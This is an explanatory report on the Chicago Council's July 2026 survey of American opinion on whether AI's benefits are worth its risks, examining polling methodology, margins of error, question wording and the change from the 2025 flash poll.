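# The Chicago Council's 2026 survey on AI: whether Americans think the benefits are worth the risks

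## The Chicago Council and how its survey is made

*Americans Say AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks* (El Baz and Bach, 2026) reports that 39 percent of Americans think the benefits of artificial intelligence (AI) are not worth its social and political risks, and 21 percent think they are. The other 40 percent said they did not know enough about AI to judge.

Lama El Baz and Caroline Bach wrote that brief, published on 29 October 2026, for the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a nonpartisan nonprofit founded in 1922. The Council's best-known research is the Chicago Council Survey, a yearly survey of American opinion on foreign policy that is part of its Lester Crown Center on US Foreign Policy. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2026) credited Lester Crown and the Crown family with funding the 2025 survey. The Council also raises money from foundations for its general work. Its *Press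 Room* lists a $500,000 gift from the MacArthur Foundation in April 2026 and earlier, larger grants from the Pritzker, McCormick and Charles Koch foundations.

Dina Smeltz, who spent 16 years in the State Department's Office of Research, leads the polling. Craig Kafura directs public opinion work alongside her. A board of outside foreign policy specialists, most of them political scientists, advises the team.

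The Council ran its first survey in 1974, in the aftermath of the Vietnam War. In *The Growing Partisan Divide on US Foreign Policy*, Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues trace the series through the Iran hostage crisis, the Soviet collapse, the attacks of September 11 and the rise of China. Its core subjects are alliances, trade, immigration, the use of military force, and whether the United States should take an active part in the world. A majority has said since 1974 that it should, including 60 percent in 2025. The Council added AI more recently, as a foreign policy subject, and conducted the 2026 survey in the middle of a year when it was also asking about tariffs, China and a war with Iran.

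Between annual surveys, the Council runs short "flash" polls with the polling company Ipsos, which take about three days and reach about a thousand people. OPB's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs, Iran* (2026) reported that two of these polls, run with the broadcaster NPR in the spring of 2026, covered China and the Iran war and reached 1,025 and 1,018 adults. An earlier flash poll, from 27–29 June 2025, supplies the 2025 figures on AI that the Council compares with its 2026 results.

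### From a random draw to a weighted sample

Ipsos conducted the June 2025 flash poll on its KnowledgePanel, a probability-based panel, meaning a standing group of respondents whom the company recruited by random sampling and which people cannot sign up for themselves. In an opt-in panel, anyone who sees the invitation may join, so nobody knows what chance a given adult had of being in the sample, and the usual formula for sampling error is no longer justified.

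The company recruits respondents in two stages. It first invites randomly chosen households to join the panel, then invites a new random sample of members to answer each survey. Many people decline at each stage. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) gives the rates for AmeriSpeak, a comparable panel run by the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago. For a survey that began two days after the Council's 2026 fieldwork ended, the weighted household recruitment rate was 24.9 percent, and 29.7 percent of the sampled panel members completed the questionnaire, for a cumulative response rate of 7.4 percent. The survey offered a small payment and interviews in English or Spanish, and 53 of its 1,165 respondents chose to answer by telephone. KnowledgePanel's rates may differ, but every panel of this kind loses people at both stages.

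The results can still be accurate despite the low rate, but this depends on the people who agreed resembling those who refused, after the pollster has corrected for the differences it can measure. The pollster makes this correction by weighting the responses. If adults without a high school diploma make up 8 percent of respondents but 10 percent of the population, each of them counts as 1.25 respondents, while people from overrepresented groups count as less than one.

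For the 2025 flash poll, Smeltz and El Baz, in *Americans Favor Greater AI and Quantum Regulation*, list what Ipsos adjusted:

- gender by age, in four age bands from 18–29 to 60 and over
- race and Hispanic ethnicity, in five groups
- education, in four levels from less than high school to a bachelor's degree or higher
- Census region, and whether the respondent lives in a metropolitan area
- household income, in six bands from under $25,000 to $150,000 and over

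The targets came from the March 2024 supplement of the Current Population Survey, a large government household survey. The list does not include political party, so the balance of Democrats and Republicans in that poll depends on the random draw and the demographic weights. It also leaves out how people use technology. People who avoid screens may well be less likely to join an online panel and more likely to distrust AI. If so, weighting by age and education would remove only part of the distortion, and the published margin of error would not show how much remained. Ipsos (2026) includes this warning with its July poll for The Washington Post: "Sampling error is not the only source of error in polls."

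### What the margin of error covers

The margin of sampling error covers only the error that comes from chance in drawing the sample. A different random draw would have reached different people and given slightly different percentages. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, about 95 in 100 draws would give a percentage within the margin of what the same method would find if it reached everyone.

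Weighting widens the margin of error, because a sample in which some people count more than others carries less information than an equally weighted sample of the same size. The design effect is the factor by which weighting increases the variance of an estimate. A common approximation, for weights that average one, is one plus the variance of the weights. If half the sample had a weight of 0.8 and the other half 1.2, the variance of the weights would be 0.04 and the design effect about 1.04.

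The 2025 flash poll had 1,022 respondents and a design effect of 1.05, which is close to that simple case. Its margin is

1.96 × √(0.25 × 1.05 / 1,022) = 0.031, or ±3.1 percentage points.

The 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, the variance when people split evenly on a question. Pollsters use it because an even split gives the widest margin. Taking the square root gives the standard error, and 95 percent of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of the middle. The margin is a little smaller for results far from 50 percent. For an answer that 21 percent gave in the same poll, it is about ±2.6 percentage points.

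A design effect of 1.05 is small. A large one widens the margin of error, as it did in NORC's ChicagoSpeaks poll of September 2025, which covered city politics and was unrelated to the Council. NORC (2025) interviewed 1,361 adults, a third more than the flash poll, but the margin was wider because the design effect was 1.97, as reported by the Illinois politics site Capitol Fax (2025). Dividing the number of interviews by the design effect gives the size of the simple random sample that would be equally precise.

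| Poll | Interviews | Design effect | Equivalent simple random sample | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council–Ipsos flash poll, June 2025 | 1,022 | 1.05 | 973 | ±3.1 |
| Chicago Council Survey, July 2025 | 2,148 | 1.07 | 2,007 | ±2.2 |
| NORC ChicagoSpeaks, September 2025 | 1,361 | 1.97 | 691 | ±3.7 |

The table also shows that the Council's annual survey of 18 to 30 July 2025 had a sample twice the size of the flash poll's. The annual survey's margin of error was only about 30 percent narrower, because precision grows with the square root of the sample size. The 2026 annual survey ran for 12 days, from 10 to 21 July. The 2025 row is a guide to what an annual survey usually looks like, but its margin of error can't be assumed to apply to the 2026 results.

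In the 2026 survey, 39 percent said the risks are not worth it and 21 percent said they are, an 18-point gap that would exceed the margin of error at any plausible sample size. Even in a sample as small as the flash poll's, with the same design effect, the margin on that gap would be about 4.7 points. Another 40 percent said they did not know enough, but the one-point difference between them and the 39 percent is too small to show which group is larger.

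Changes over time have a larger margin of error than single figures because both polls contribute error. The margin on a change is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. Between the 2025 flash poll and an annual survey with a margin of ±2.2 points, it is about ±3.8 points, so a shift of two or three points could be sampling error. Margins for subgroups are larger still, at ±5.8 points for a group of 300 people with the flash poll's design effect.

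### The threat scale, the don't-know answer and the party groups

The Council has long asked people to rate possible threats. In the 2025 flash poll, respondents could call each threat critical, important but not critical, or unimportant. Council reports usually give only the share who chose the top rating. Smeltz and El Baz explain in a note to the flash poll that majorities rated every threat on their list as at least important, so only the top rating distinguished one threat from another.

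The Council reports that 51 percent of Americans see AI as a critical threat, but the other 49 percent are not all unworried, since many of them may have picked the middle answer. The annual survey asks about threats to the vital interests of the United States in the next ten years, not threats to the respondent. The flash poll asked about particular harms from advanced technology, such as misinformation and job loss. Both polls use the term "critical threat", but because their questions differ, a percentage from one cannot serve as a baseline for the other.

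When the question stays the same, the scale can show large changes in opinion. In 1998, 58 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans called immigration a critical threat. By 2025, 14 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans did.

On several technology questions, the Council offers an answer along the lines of "I don't know enough to say". In the flash poll, as many as 43 percent chose it. The option means people don't have to invent an opinion on the spot, a real risk with a subject as new as AI. It also lets people who lean one way but feel unqualified avoid answering, and the results don't show which reason people had. The reported percentages include everyone, whether or not they gave an opinion. The 39 and 21 percent are therefore shares of the whole sample, and they add up to 100 with the 40 percent who did not know, although El Baz and Bach introduce them as the views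 of "those who know enough to opine".

Within the same survey, the share of respondents who pick neither option varies by subject. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reports that 57 percent chose friendly cooperation with China and 40 percent chose limiting its power, leaving 3 percent who picked neither. On the risks and benefits of AI, 40 percent picked neither. Some of the difference may come from the form of the two questions, but Americans have also had decades to form a view of China.

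The Council reports most results for Democrats, Republicans and Independents. It also splits Democrats into two groups, liberals in one and moderates and conservatives in the other. It splits people who call themselves Republicans by whether they also call themselves supporters of Donald Trump's "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement. MAGA Republicans made up 61 percent of Republicans in 2026, so any figure for the whole party is closer to the MAGA figure than to the non-MAGA one.

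These divisions can show disagreements that a party average hides. On China, 63 percent of MAGA Republicans wanted to limit its power, while 57 percent of non-MAGA Republicans preferred cooperation. Both Democratic groups favoured cooperation, with 72 percent support among liberals and 64 percent among moderates and conservatives. But the groups are smaller than the parties, so their margins of error are wider, and people can move between them. When a Republican stops identifying with MAGA, the averages of both Republican groups can change even if nobody's opinion about AI has.

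### From July to October

The Council published the results of its July 2026 survey in several reports. Kafura's report on China came first, on 21 September, three days before the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, was due at the White House. The main report, *Americans, Foreign Policy, and the 2026 Midterms* (Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues, 2026), followed on 1 October and covered how voters linked the Iran war and tariffs to the cost of living. Smeltz presented the survey the same day at a public event, *The State of American Opinion* (Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 2026), with John Lapinski, who directs the elections unit at NBC News.

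The brief on AI came out on 29 October, 100 days after the last interview and five days before the midterm elections. That autumn the Chicago Council on Global Affairs also issued briefs on Israel, India, immigration and sanctions on Russia.

A delay of this length is ordinary for the annual survey. The Council finished interviewing for the 2025 wave on 30 July and announced its main report on 28 January 2026, almost six months later. Attitudes to alliances or trade seldom shift much in a few months, but AI changes faster. The brief's figures describe what Americans thought in mid-July, so they don't reflect anything that happened from August to October.

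## What the Council found about AI before 2026

In September 2023, ten months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Council asked Americans which of five dangers to humanity concerned them most. Nuclear war came first with 37 percent, followed by climate change (30 percent), a pandemic (16 percent) and AI (14 percent). The fifth danger, a deadly asteroid, was a low concern in every party, according to El Baz and Park in *Americans More Concerned about Threats at Home Than Abroad*.

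Ipsos asked the question in that year's Chicago Council Survey, interviewing 3,242 adults between 7 and 18 September. The gap between AI and a pandemic was two points. If the whole sample answered the question, the margin of error on that gap is about 2.1 points, so the survey can't show which worried more people.

The 14 percent put AI ahead of nuclear war and climate change. Many others may have worried about AI too, but less than about something else. In 2026 people rated AI on its own as a threat to the United States, so comparing the 51 percent who called it critical with the 14 percent doesn't show that concern rose.

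In 2023, 22 percent of Republicans named AI as their top concern, compared with 15 percent of Independents and 7 percent of Democrats. By 2026, El Baz and Bach report, Democrats were the most likely to call it a critical threat. The earlier question explains part of this change because it allowed only one answer, so a Democrat who feared both climate change and AI had to leave one out. Half of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 9 percent of Republicans. But among people who did not choose climate change, Republicans were still more likely than Democrats to choose AI, by about 24 percent to 14 percent.

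In 2023, the Council also asked about its usual list of threats to the United States. Cyberattacks on US computers ranked highest, with 72 percent calling them critical and almost no difference between the parties. El Baz and Park give no rating for AI on that list. *Americans Say Weakening Democracy Is the Most Critical Threat to the United States*, the Council's report on its 2024 survey, gives no rating for AI either. The threats it lists range from weakening democracy, at 67 percent, to the lack of a peace agreement between Israel and the Palestinians, at 31 percent. Neither report provides an earlier figure to compare with the 51 percent.

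The annual survey of July 2025 touched on AI indirectly, through questions about technology and China. The Council's *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* reports that 58 percent considered keeping the American edge in high technology a very important goal in relations with China, and 68 percent supported barring US companies from selling sensitive high-tech products there. Republican support for the ban held steady at 83 percent, but Democratic support fell from 78 percent in 2024 to 56 percent. Some respondents may have had AI chips in mind, but the Council asked about "high-tech" products in general, and the answers may reflect views of China more than views of any one technology.

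### A poll about two technologies

The Council had asked about AI in much more detail a few weeks earlier, in the June flash poll. Most of the poll's questions were about "advanced technologies like artificial intelligence (AI) and quantum computing", so the answers are opinions about the two together. Quantum computers could do certain calculations far faster than ordinary machines, including calculations that would break much of the encryption now protecting bank and government data.

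Smeltz and El Baz report that 64 percent of respondents were at least somewhat familiar with AI and 21 percent with quantum computing. More were familiar with semiconductor chips (35 percent) and cryptocurrency (43 percent) than with quantum computing. Familiarity with AI ranged from 47 percent among Baby Boomers to about three-quarters among Millennials and Generation Z. It also rose with education, from 48 percent of people without a high school diploma to 75 percent of those with a bachelor's degree. Familiarity with quantum computing was 28 percent or lower in every generation and education group.

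These are people's own judgements of what they know. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), based on a survey from 9–15 June, found that 95 percent of adults had heard at least a little about AI. So most of the 36 percent who told the Council they were unfamiliar with AI had probably heard of it but didn't feel they knew it.

At the start of the poll, the Council asked people how they felt about the adoption of these technologies, with four answers from excitement to concern and a don't-know option. The table gives the percentages for all respondents and for those who said they were very or somewhat familiar with each technology.

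| Answer | Everyone | Familiar with AI | Familiar with quantum computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excited about the possibilities | 7 | 9 | 14 |
| Mostly excited, somewhat concerned | 22 | 29 | 38 |
| Mostly concerned, somewhat excited | 26 | 29 | 30 |
| Concerned about the risks | 25 | 21 | 15 |
| Don't know enough to say | 19 | 11 | 3 |

Overall, 51 percent of respondents were more concerned about AI and 29 percent were more excited. Each total combines a mixed answer and an unmixed one. Of all respondents, 48 percent chose one of the two mixed answers, while 25 percent expressed only concern and 7 percent only excitement.

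People familiar with AI were more excited than the public as a whole (38 percent against 29) and less likely to say they didn't know, but about as concerned (50 percent against 51). Among people familiar with quantum computing, 52 percent were excited and 45 percent concerned. That group contained only about 215 people, so the seven-point gap has a margin of error of about 13 points, and Smeltz and El Baz are right to call the group divided at best. These differences also do not show that learning about a technology makes people like it, since people who already like it may be the ones who read about it.

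When the Council asked about respondents' own lives, the answers were much more evenly spread than on the opening question. 28 percent expected AI and quantum computing to affect them at least somewhat positively, 24 percent expected a negative effect, 22 percent expected neither, and 25 percent didn't know. Some people who were concerned about adoption in general evidently did not expect it to harm them personally. The four-point gap between positive and negative answers is slightly smaller than its margin of error, so the poll doesn't establish that optimists outnumbered pessimists.

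### Rating the benefits and the threats

The Council then listed for respondents five benefits that these technologies "can provide" and five potential threats. Respondents rated each benefit as very important, somewhat important or not important at all, and each threat on the usual three-point scale. The table shows the percentage who chose the top rating.

| Item | Everyone | Familiar with AI | Familiar with quantum computing |
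|---|---|---|---|
| **Benefits: very important** | | | |
| Diagnosing diseases and recommending treatment | 51 | 58 | 66 |
| Stronger data encryption | 49 | 55 | 63 |
| Better supply chains, traffic flows and logistics | 37 | 42 | 52 |
| Writing and debugging software | 31 | 34 | 38 |
| Analysing financial data for investment | 27 | 30 | 32 |
| **Threats: critical** | | | |
| AI-generated misinformation | 62 | 69 | 71 |
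| Erosion of data privacy and security | 58 | 62 | 59 |
| Decryption of critical data infrastructure by malign actors | 51 | 54 | 64 |
| Job loss | 45 | 48 | 43 |
| Concentration of power among tech companies | 41 | 43 | 50 |

Smeltz and El Baz label the familiar groups in the threat rows "very familiar" with the technology, so these groups may be narrower than those in the benefit rows.

Respondents rated benefits in medicine and data security as the most important, ahead of uses that mainly help businesses and investors. A high rating doesn't mean that people expected the benefit, since someone who doubted that AI could diagnose disease reliably could still say that reliable diagnosis would be very important. The threat ratings are also ambiguous, because a person may call a threat critical if it seems likely or if it would do great damage.

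People familiar with AI were more likely than the public to give the top rating to each benefit and each threat. Among the threats, the difference was largest for misinformation, which 69 percent of those familiar with AI called critical, compared with 62 percent of the public.

Job loss came fourth, although it often dominates public debate about AI. Smeltz and El Baz compare this result with a 2024 Pew survey in which 73 percent were concerned that technology would leave fewer jobs for cashiers within 20 years, 67 percent for factory workers, and 43 percent for teachers. People may think of job losses more readily when asked about specific occupations than when they see "job loss" in a list, so the lower figure in the Council's poll isn't good evidence that they were unconcerned about jobs.

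The lists also limited the answers people could give. In June 2025 Pew Research Center asked respondents to explain in their own words why they rated AI's risks or benefits as high or low. Its *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025) reports that people with a negative view most often said that AI erodes human abilities and connections. None of the Council's five threats covers that. Misinformation was the greatest worry of the five, but a different threat might have ranked first on a longer list.

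### Federal money and regulation

The Council found no clear preference on public investment in AI and quantum computing. The largest group, 41 percent, said they didn't know enough to say. Another 22 percent wanted the federal government to keep its spending at the current level, 19 percent wanted more and 17 percent wanted less.

Most people who had a view on regulation thought there was too little. In the whole sample, 44 percent said there was not enough regulation of advanced technologies like AI and quantum computing, 11 percent said there was just enough, 7 percent said there was too much, and 37 percent didn't know. El Baz and Bach use these answers as their baseline for 2026, when 16 percent didn't know.

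The 44 percent looks low beside the 71 percent who wanted more regulation of AI in a 2025 YouGov survey cited by Smeltz and El Baz. Much of the difference may come from how the pollsters handled people without an opinion. Among respondents in the Council's poll who gave a substantive answer, 71 percent also said there was not enough regulation. The exact match is partly luck, because YouGov worded its question differently and asked about AI alone. But a large share of don't-knows can greatly lower a headline figure even when the balance of opinion is the same.

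The Council also asked who should be most responsible for regulating:

- a consortium of researchers and academics who specialise in the technologies: 26 percent
- the federal government: 21 percent
- technology companies: 7 percent
- international organisations: 5 percent
- state governments: 4 percent
- local governments: 2 percent

The experts' lead over the federal government is just larger than its margin of error. It disappears if the three levels of government count as one, since together they drew 27 percent. Experts can write standards and test systems, but in most fields only a government can make companies comply. The question asked people to choose between experts and government, so it can't show how many would want experts to set the rules and the government to enforce them.

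### From a clear lean to an even split

After the lists of benefits and threats, the Council asked whether the social and political risks of adopting AI and quantum computing were worth the economic, technological and scientific benefits. About as many people said the risks were worth it (29 percent) as said they were not (27 percent), and 43 percent said they didn't know enough to say. The 27 percent is the baseline for the 39 percent that El Baz and Bach report for 2026.

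At the start of the poll, the same 1,022 people had leaned towards concern by 22 points. The next table compares the answers to the two questions, in percent.

| | Opening question | Trade-off question |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned / not worth it | 51 | 27 |
| More excited / worth it | 29 | 29 |
| Don't know enough to say | 19 | 43 |
| Negative share of opinion-holders | 64 | 48 |

The positive share stayed at 29 percent, the negative share fell by 24 points, and the don't-know share rose by 24. Only the individual responses could show whether a quarter of the sample went from concern to uncertainty, because the totals could hide other shifts. For example, some excited people may have become unsure while a similar number of concerned people decided that the benefits were worth the risks.

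One possible cause is the order of the questions. People answered the opening question with whatever they already had in mind about AI, which for many may have been bad news. By the time they reached the trade-off question, they had read about medical diagnosis and stronger encryption, and some may have given these benefits more weight as a result. Smeltz and El Baz observe that the public seemed less certain after rating the lists.

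The ratings don't fit this explanation well. On average, 51 percent called each threat critical, while 39 percent called each benefit very important. "Critical" and "very important" aren't equivalent, but if people had simply added up the lists, most would probably have come out against the technologies. The lists may instead have made the subject look more complicated, leaving people less willing to judge it. That would explain the rise in don't-know answers better than it would explain a new enthusiasm for AI.

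A pollster can test for an order effect by asking a random half of the respondents the trade-off question before they see any lists. With about 511 people in each half, the test would reliably detect only differences of around six points or more, but it would detect an effect large enough to explain most of the change. Smeltz and El Baz report no such experiment, so the size of the order effect in this poll is unknown.

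The difference in wording could have produced much of the contrast even if the order of the questions had no effect. The opening question asked how people felt about AI, while the trade-off question asked them to judge it. The 26 percent who were mostly concerned but somewhat excited could consistently say that the benefits were worth the risks.

The Council also described the risks more narrowly than the benefits. It asked about "social and political" risks, a phrase that doesn't obviously include job loss or an attack on encrypted data, although respondents had just rated both as threats. It described the benefits as economic, technological and scientific, which covers nearly everything on the list of benefits. A respondent who read the question literally would have weighed most of the possible benefits against only some of the possible risks.

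A Pew Research Center survey from the same month asked people to rate AI's risks and benefits for society separately. It found that 57 percent rated the risks as high and 25 percent rated the benefits as high. Pew didn't ask the 15 percent who rated both as high whether the benefits outweighed the risks. The Council did ask for a comparison, but its question also covered quantum computing, so the contrast between the two polls can't be attributed to the question format alone.

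People probably used the don't-know option differently in the two Council questions. The opening question had two mixed answers for people with mixed feelings. The trade-off question offered only worth it or not worth it, so "I don't know enough to say" was the closest option to a middle position. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, reports that 37 percent of people chose a middle answer when offered one in a recent Pew survey. Some of the 43 percent who chose "I don't know enough to say" in the Council's survey may have known a fair amount about AI but found the benefits and risks too evenly balanced to choose.

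Smeltz and El Baz attribute the high share of "don't know" answers largely to people's limited understanding of quantum computing. That must be part of the reason, since 79 percent were unfamiliar with it. On the opening question, only 3 percent of people familiar with quantum computing said they didn't know enough, compared with 19 percent of the whole sample. On the one policy question that named AI alone, about a proposed ban on state AI laws, 29 percent answered "don't know", eight points lower than on the general question about regulation.

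But the Council named both AI and quantum computing in the opening question and in the trade-off question, so unfamiliarity with quantum computing can't explain why the share of people answering "don't know" more than doubled between them. Responses to the other questions about the two technologies suggest that the share also depended on what people were asked to judge. About a fifth couldn't say how they felt, and a quarter couldn't say how the technologies would affect their own lives. The share was around 40 percent for the questions on regulation and federal spending, which require some idea of what the government already does.

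It is harder to tell whether naming quantum computing made the answers more positive or more negative. Two weeks before the Council's poll, Pew Research Center asked about AI alone and found 50 percent more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. Pew's 50 percent is almost identical to the Council's 51 percent, but each question could have lowered the concerned share for a different reason. Pew offered a middle answer, which tends to reduce that share, while the Council named a second, unfamiliar technology, which may have reduced it by leading more people to answer "don't know".

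There is no similar check for the trade-off result, on which the comparison with 2026 depends. Some of the 27 percent who said the risks weren't worth it may have been thinking of broken encryption, and some of the 43 percent may have had a view of AI but not of quantum computing. A later question about AI alone could get different answers from the same people even if none of them had changed their minds.

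## July 2026: are the benefits worth the risks?

The Council asked about the trade-off again in its annual survey of 10–21 July 2026, just over a year after the flash poll. As El Baz and Bach describe it, respondents judged whether the social and political risks of AI are worth its economic, technological and scientific benefits. Thirty-nine percent said they are not, 21 percent said they are, and 40 percent said they did not know enough to assess them.

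The descriptions of the risks and benefits are the same as in 2025, but El Baz and Bach mention only AI, not quantum computing. The Council probably dropped quantum computing from the 2026 question, though El Baz and Bach may have shortened the question's wording in their summary.

### Whether the title fits the result

In the whole sample, 39 percent said the benefits of AI are not worth the risks and 21 percent said they are. Among the 60 percent who gave an opinion, the split was 65 to 35 percent. El Baz and Bach describe this as "twice as many", and the ratio is about 1.9 to 1.

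El Baz and Bach's title, *Americans Say AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks*, gives the view of the larger group among people who took a side. There is a reasonable case for it, since they did not write "most Americans" and the lead is far too large to be sampling error. They also report the 40 percent first, in the same key finding as the other two figures. A year earlier, the Council based a similar title, *Americans Favor Greater AI and Quantum Regulation*, on the 44 percent who said there was not enough regulation, in a poll where 37 percent didn't know.

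The title is arguably misleading, because 61 percent of respondents did not say what it attributes to Americans. Many people will see the title without the figures, and most of them will probably take "Americans say" to mean that a majority said it. The line under the title makes this more likely because it begins "Half of Americans also say", and "also" suggests that at least half agreed with the claim in the title too.

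Other reports from the same survey give readers reason to expect a majority. Kafura wrote that Americans "favor greater engagement with Beijing" when 57 percent chose cooperation. Smeltz and colleagues used the heading "Most Say Iran War Not Worth the Costs" when 68 percent said the war had not been worth fighting and 31 percent said it had. The war question closely resembles the one on AI, since respondents weighed costs against benefits in both. The two answers on the war leave out 1 percent of respondents, compared with 40 percent on AI.

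A survey is supposed to describe the whole public, including the undecided. Elections don't count people who don't vote, but that doesn't justify leaving the undecided out of a survey, because an election has to produce a winner. The title is right about which view is more common but overstates how many people hold it. "More Americans Say AI Is Not Worth the Risks Than Say It Is" would have been accurate, if less striking.

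### If the undecided had to choose

The undecided 40 percent could change the result, but only if they lean heavily toward "worth it". If they all had to choose, "not worth it" would reach a majority with just over 11 of the 40 points, a little more than a quarter. "Worth it" would need 29 points, nearly three-quarters, to tie at 50 percent.

The table shows the result, in percent, under several assumptions about how the undecided would divide.

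| How the undecided divide | Not worth it | Worth it |
|---|---|---|
| Like people unfamiliar with AI in 2025 (see below) | 71 | 29 |
| Like opinion-holders in 2026 | 65 | 35 |
| Evenly | 59 | 41 |
| Like opinion-holders in 2025 | 58 | 42 |
| Nearly three to one for "worth it" | 50 | 50 |

Sampling error makes little difference here. If the true share for "not worth it" were 37 percent and the undecided share stayed at 40 percent, about a third of the undecided would have to join that side to give it a majority.

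The top row comes from the 2025 flash poll. Smeltz and El Baz report results for the whole sample and for the 64 percent who were familiar with AI, so we can estimate how the other 36 percent answered. Among people familiar with AI, 50 percent were more concerned and 38 percent more excited. In the whole sample, the figures were 51 and 29 percent. This implies that about 53 percent of the unfamiliar were more concerned and only about 13 percent more excited, with a third answering "don't know". Rounding in the published figures could move each estimate by about three points.

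So the people who knew least about AI were about as concerned as everyone else and much less excited. If people who were undecided in 2026 resemble them, pressing them for an answer would produce a clear majority for "not worth it". The comparison is loose, though, because people can be familiar with AI and still feel unable to weigh its risks against its benefits, and they can be concerned about a technology without thinking it isn't worth having.

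Many of the 40 percent who were undecided on the trade-off do not seem to have been simply uninformed. In the same survey, 16 percent said they did not know enough to say how much regulation there should be. If everyone answered both questions, at least 24 percent of respondents, or three in five of the undecided, had a view on regulation but not on the trade-off.

That pattern makes sense because a person can decide whether AI needs more or fewer rules without first working out whether it does more good than harm. Judging the technology overall means comparing things like medical advances and political misinformation, which have no common unit, and guessing how large each will become.

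Pew Research Center (2026) also found high uncertainty about AI. In June 2026, 33 percent of its respondents were not sure whether the United States or China was more advanced in developing AI, a factual question whose answer few people can check. An even larger share declined to give a judgement in the Council's survey, although they could have based it on their own values and experience.

Pollsters have a standard way to find out which way undecided people lean. In its September 2026 poll, AP-NORC (2026) asked people whether they approved of how Donald Trump was handling the presidency, then asked those who didn't know or had skipped the question which way they leaned "if you had to choose". A similar follow-up on AI would have replaced the assumptions in the table with a measurement, and the Council could still have published the 40 percent.

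Leaning answers need some care because people who have just said they don't know enough may answer the follow-up from a general mood or the last story they saw, and may answer differently a week later. A majority that appeared only after a follow-up would be weaker evidence of public opinion than a majority on the original question. The follow-up would still show whether the undecided were closer to the 39 percent or to the 21 percent.

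### The change since 2025

El Baz and Bach report that the share of Americans saying the benefits of AI are not worth the risks rose from 27 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2026. Over the same period, the share saying the benefits are worth the risks fell from 29 to 21 percent, and the share saying they don't know fell from 43 to 40 percent.

To see which of these changes chance could explain, each can be compared with its standard error. The calculation below uses the flash poll's sample size and design effect for 2025 and, for 2026, assumes those that the Chicago Council on Global Affairs reported for its previous annual survey. The standard error of the change in "not worth it" is then

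√(0.27 × 0.73 × 1.05 / 1,022 + 0.39 × 0.61 × 1.07 / 2,148) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points.

The first term is the variance from 2025, and the second is the assumed variance from 2026. At the 95 percent level, a change exceeds sampling error if it is more than 1.96 times its standard error.

| | June 2025 (%) | July 2026 (%) | Change (points) | Standard error | Change ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
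| Not worth it | 27 | 39 | +12 | 1.8 | 6.7 |
| Worth it | 29 | 21 | −8 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| Don't know enough | 43 | 40 | −3 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Not worth it, among opinion-holders | 48 | 65 | +17 | 2.5 | 6.6 |

The rise in "not worth it" and the fall in "worth it" are both far larger than chance would produce. The three-point fall in "don't know" could be due to chance, because two polls of these sizes would differ by at least that much about one time in eight even if nothing had changed. The unrounded fall could also be anywhere from two to four points.

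These conclusions hardly depend on the assumed sample size. If the 2026 survey had been no larger than the flash poll, the rise in "not worth it" would still be 5.7 standard errors and the fall in "worth it" 4.1. The fall in "worth it" would be within sampling error only if the 2026 survey were no more precise than a simple random sample of about 114 people.

The "don't know" share fell by only three points, so the change was not mainly a matter of undecided people making up their minds. Even if all three points had gone to "not worth it", most of that side's gain would still have to match the loss from "worth it". Some people may have switched directly from one side to the other. Others may have stopped being sure that the benefits were worth the risks, while a similar number of undecided people turned against AI. The two polls give only totals, so they can't show how many people changed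 in each way.

The stable don't-know share on the trade-off question also complicates El Baz and Bach's claim elsewhere in the brief that the public has "grown more knowledgeable about AI". They base this claim on the share unable to answer on regulation, which fell from 37 to 16 percent. If people had become generally more confident in their knowledge, the don't-know share should have fallen sharply on the trade-off question too.

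### What else changed between the two polls

Apart from sampling error, either of two differences between the polls could have changed the answers even if nobody changed their mind. The polls seem to have asked about different technologies, and they put the trade-off question in different contexts.

The table fits a real shift in opinion, which would lower "worth it", raise "not worth it" and could move "don't know" either way or not at all. A real shift would also show up when other pollsters repeated an unchanged question, but that evidence is mixed. Gallup (2026) found that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2026, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reported that views had become more negative. But Pew Research Center's share of people more concerned than excited barely changed, from 50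 percent in June 2025 to 52 percent in the recent survey that Roser cites.

A rise of 12 points in 13 months is large, but the Council has recorded comparable changes, such as the rise in support for cooperation with China from 40 percent in 2024 to 57 percent in 2026. The answers on regulation are weaker evidence of a real shift. The share who said there was not enough regulation rose from 44 to 52 percent of all respondents, but fell from about 71 to about 63 percent of those with an opinion. If people had turned against AI, the share among those with an opinion would more likely have risen.

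Smeltz and El Baz thought so many people answered "don't know" in 2025 mainly because they were unfamiliar with quantum computing. If they were right and the Council dropped quantum computing in 2026, many of these people should have been able to give an opinion. The don't-know share fell by 21 points on the regulation question but by only three on the trade-off question. If the Council did drop quantum computing, and nothing else pushed the share back up, then quantum computing had not stopped most people from weighing the benefits and risks.

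Removing quantum computing is also unlikely to explain most of the eight-point fall in "worth it" answers. People familiar with quantum computing were the most excited group in the flash poll, so some of them may have answered with its benefits in mind. But they were only 21 percent of the sample, so they could account for the whole fall only if nearly two in five of them thought the risks were worth it for the two technologies together but not for AI alone. Respondents who knew little about quantum computing may also have liked the sound of better encryption, so removing it could explain part of the fall.

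Question order is harder to dismiss. If the flash poll's lists of benefits and threats made answers to the trade-off question more favourable, then asking it without the lists would return opinion to where it was before respondents saw them. In June 2025, before seeing the lists, 64 percent of opinion-holders were more concerned than excited, and in July 2026, 65 percent of opinion-holders said "not worth it". On this account, Americans were about as negative in 2025 as in 2026, and the lists produced the even split in 2025.

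The close match between 64 and 65 percent offers some support for the explanation, but it compares a feeling with a judgement. The don't-know share also fits the explanation poorly. It rose from 19 to 43 percent between the two questions in the flash poll, and if reading the lists had caused much of that rise, removing them should have lowered the share by much more than three points. The share could have stayed high because the trade-off question had no middle answer, but the explanation would then need a second cause.

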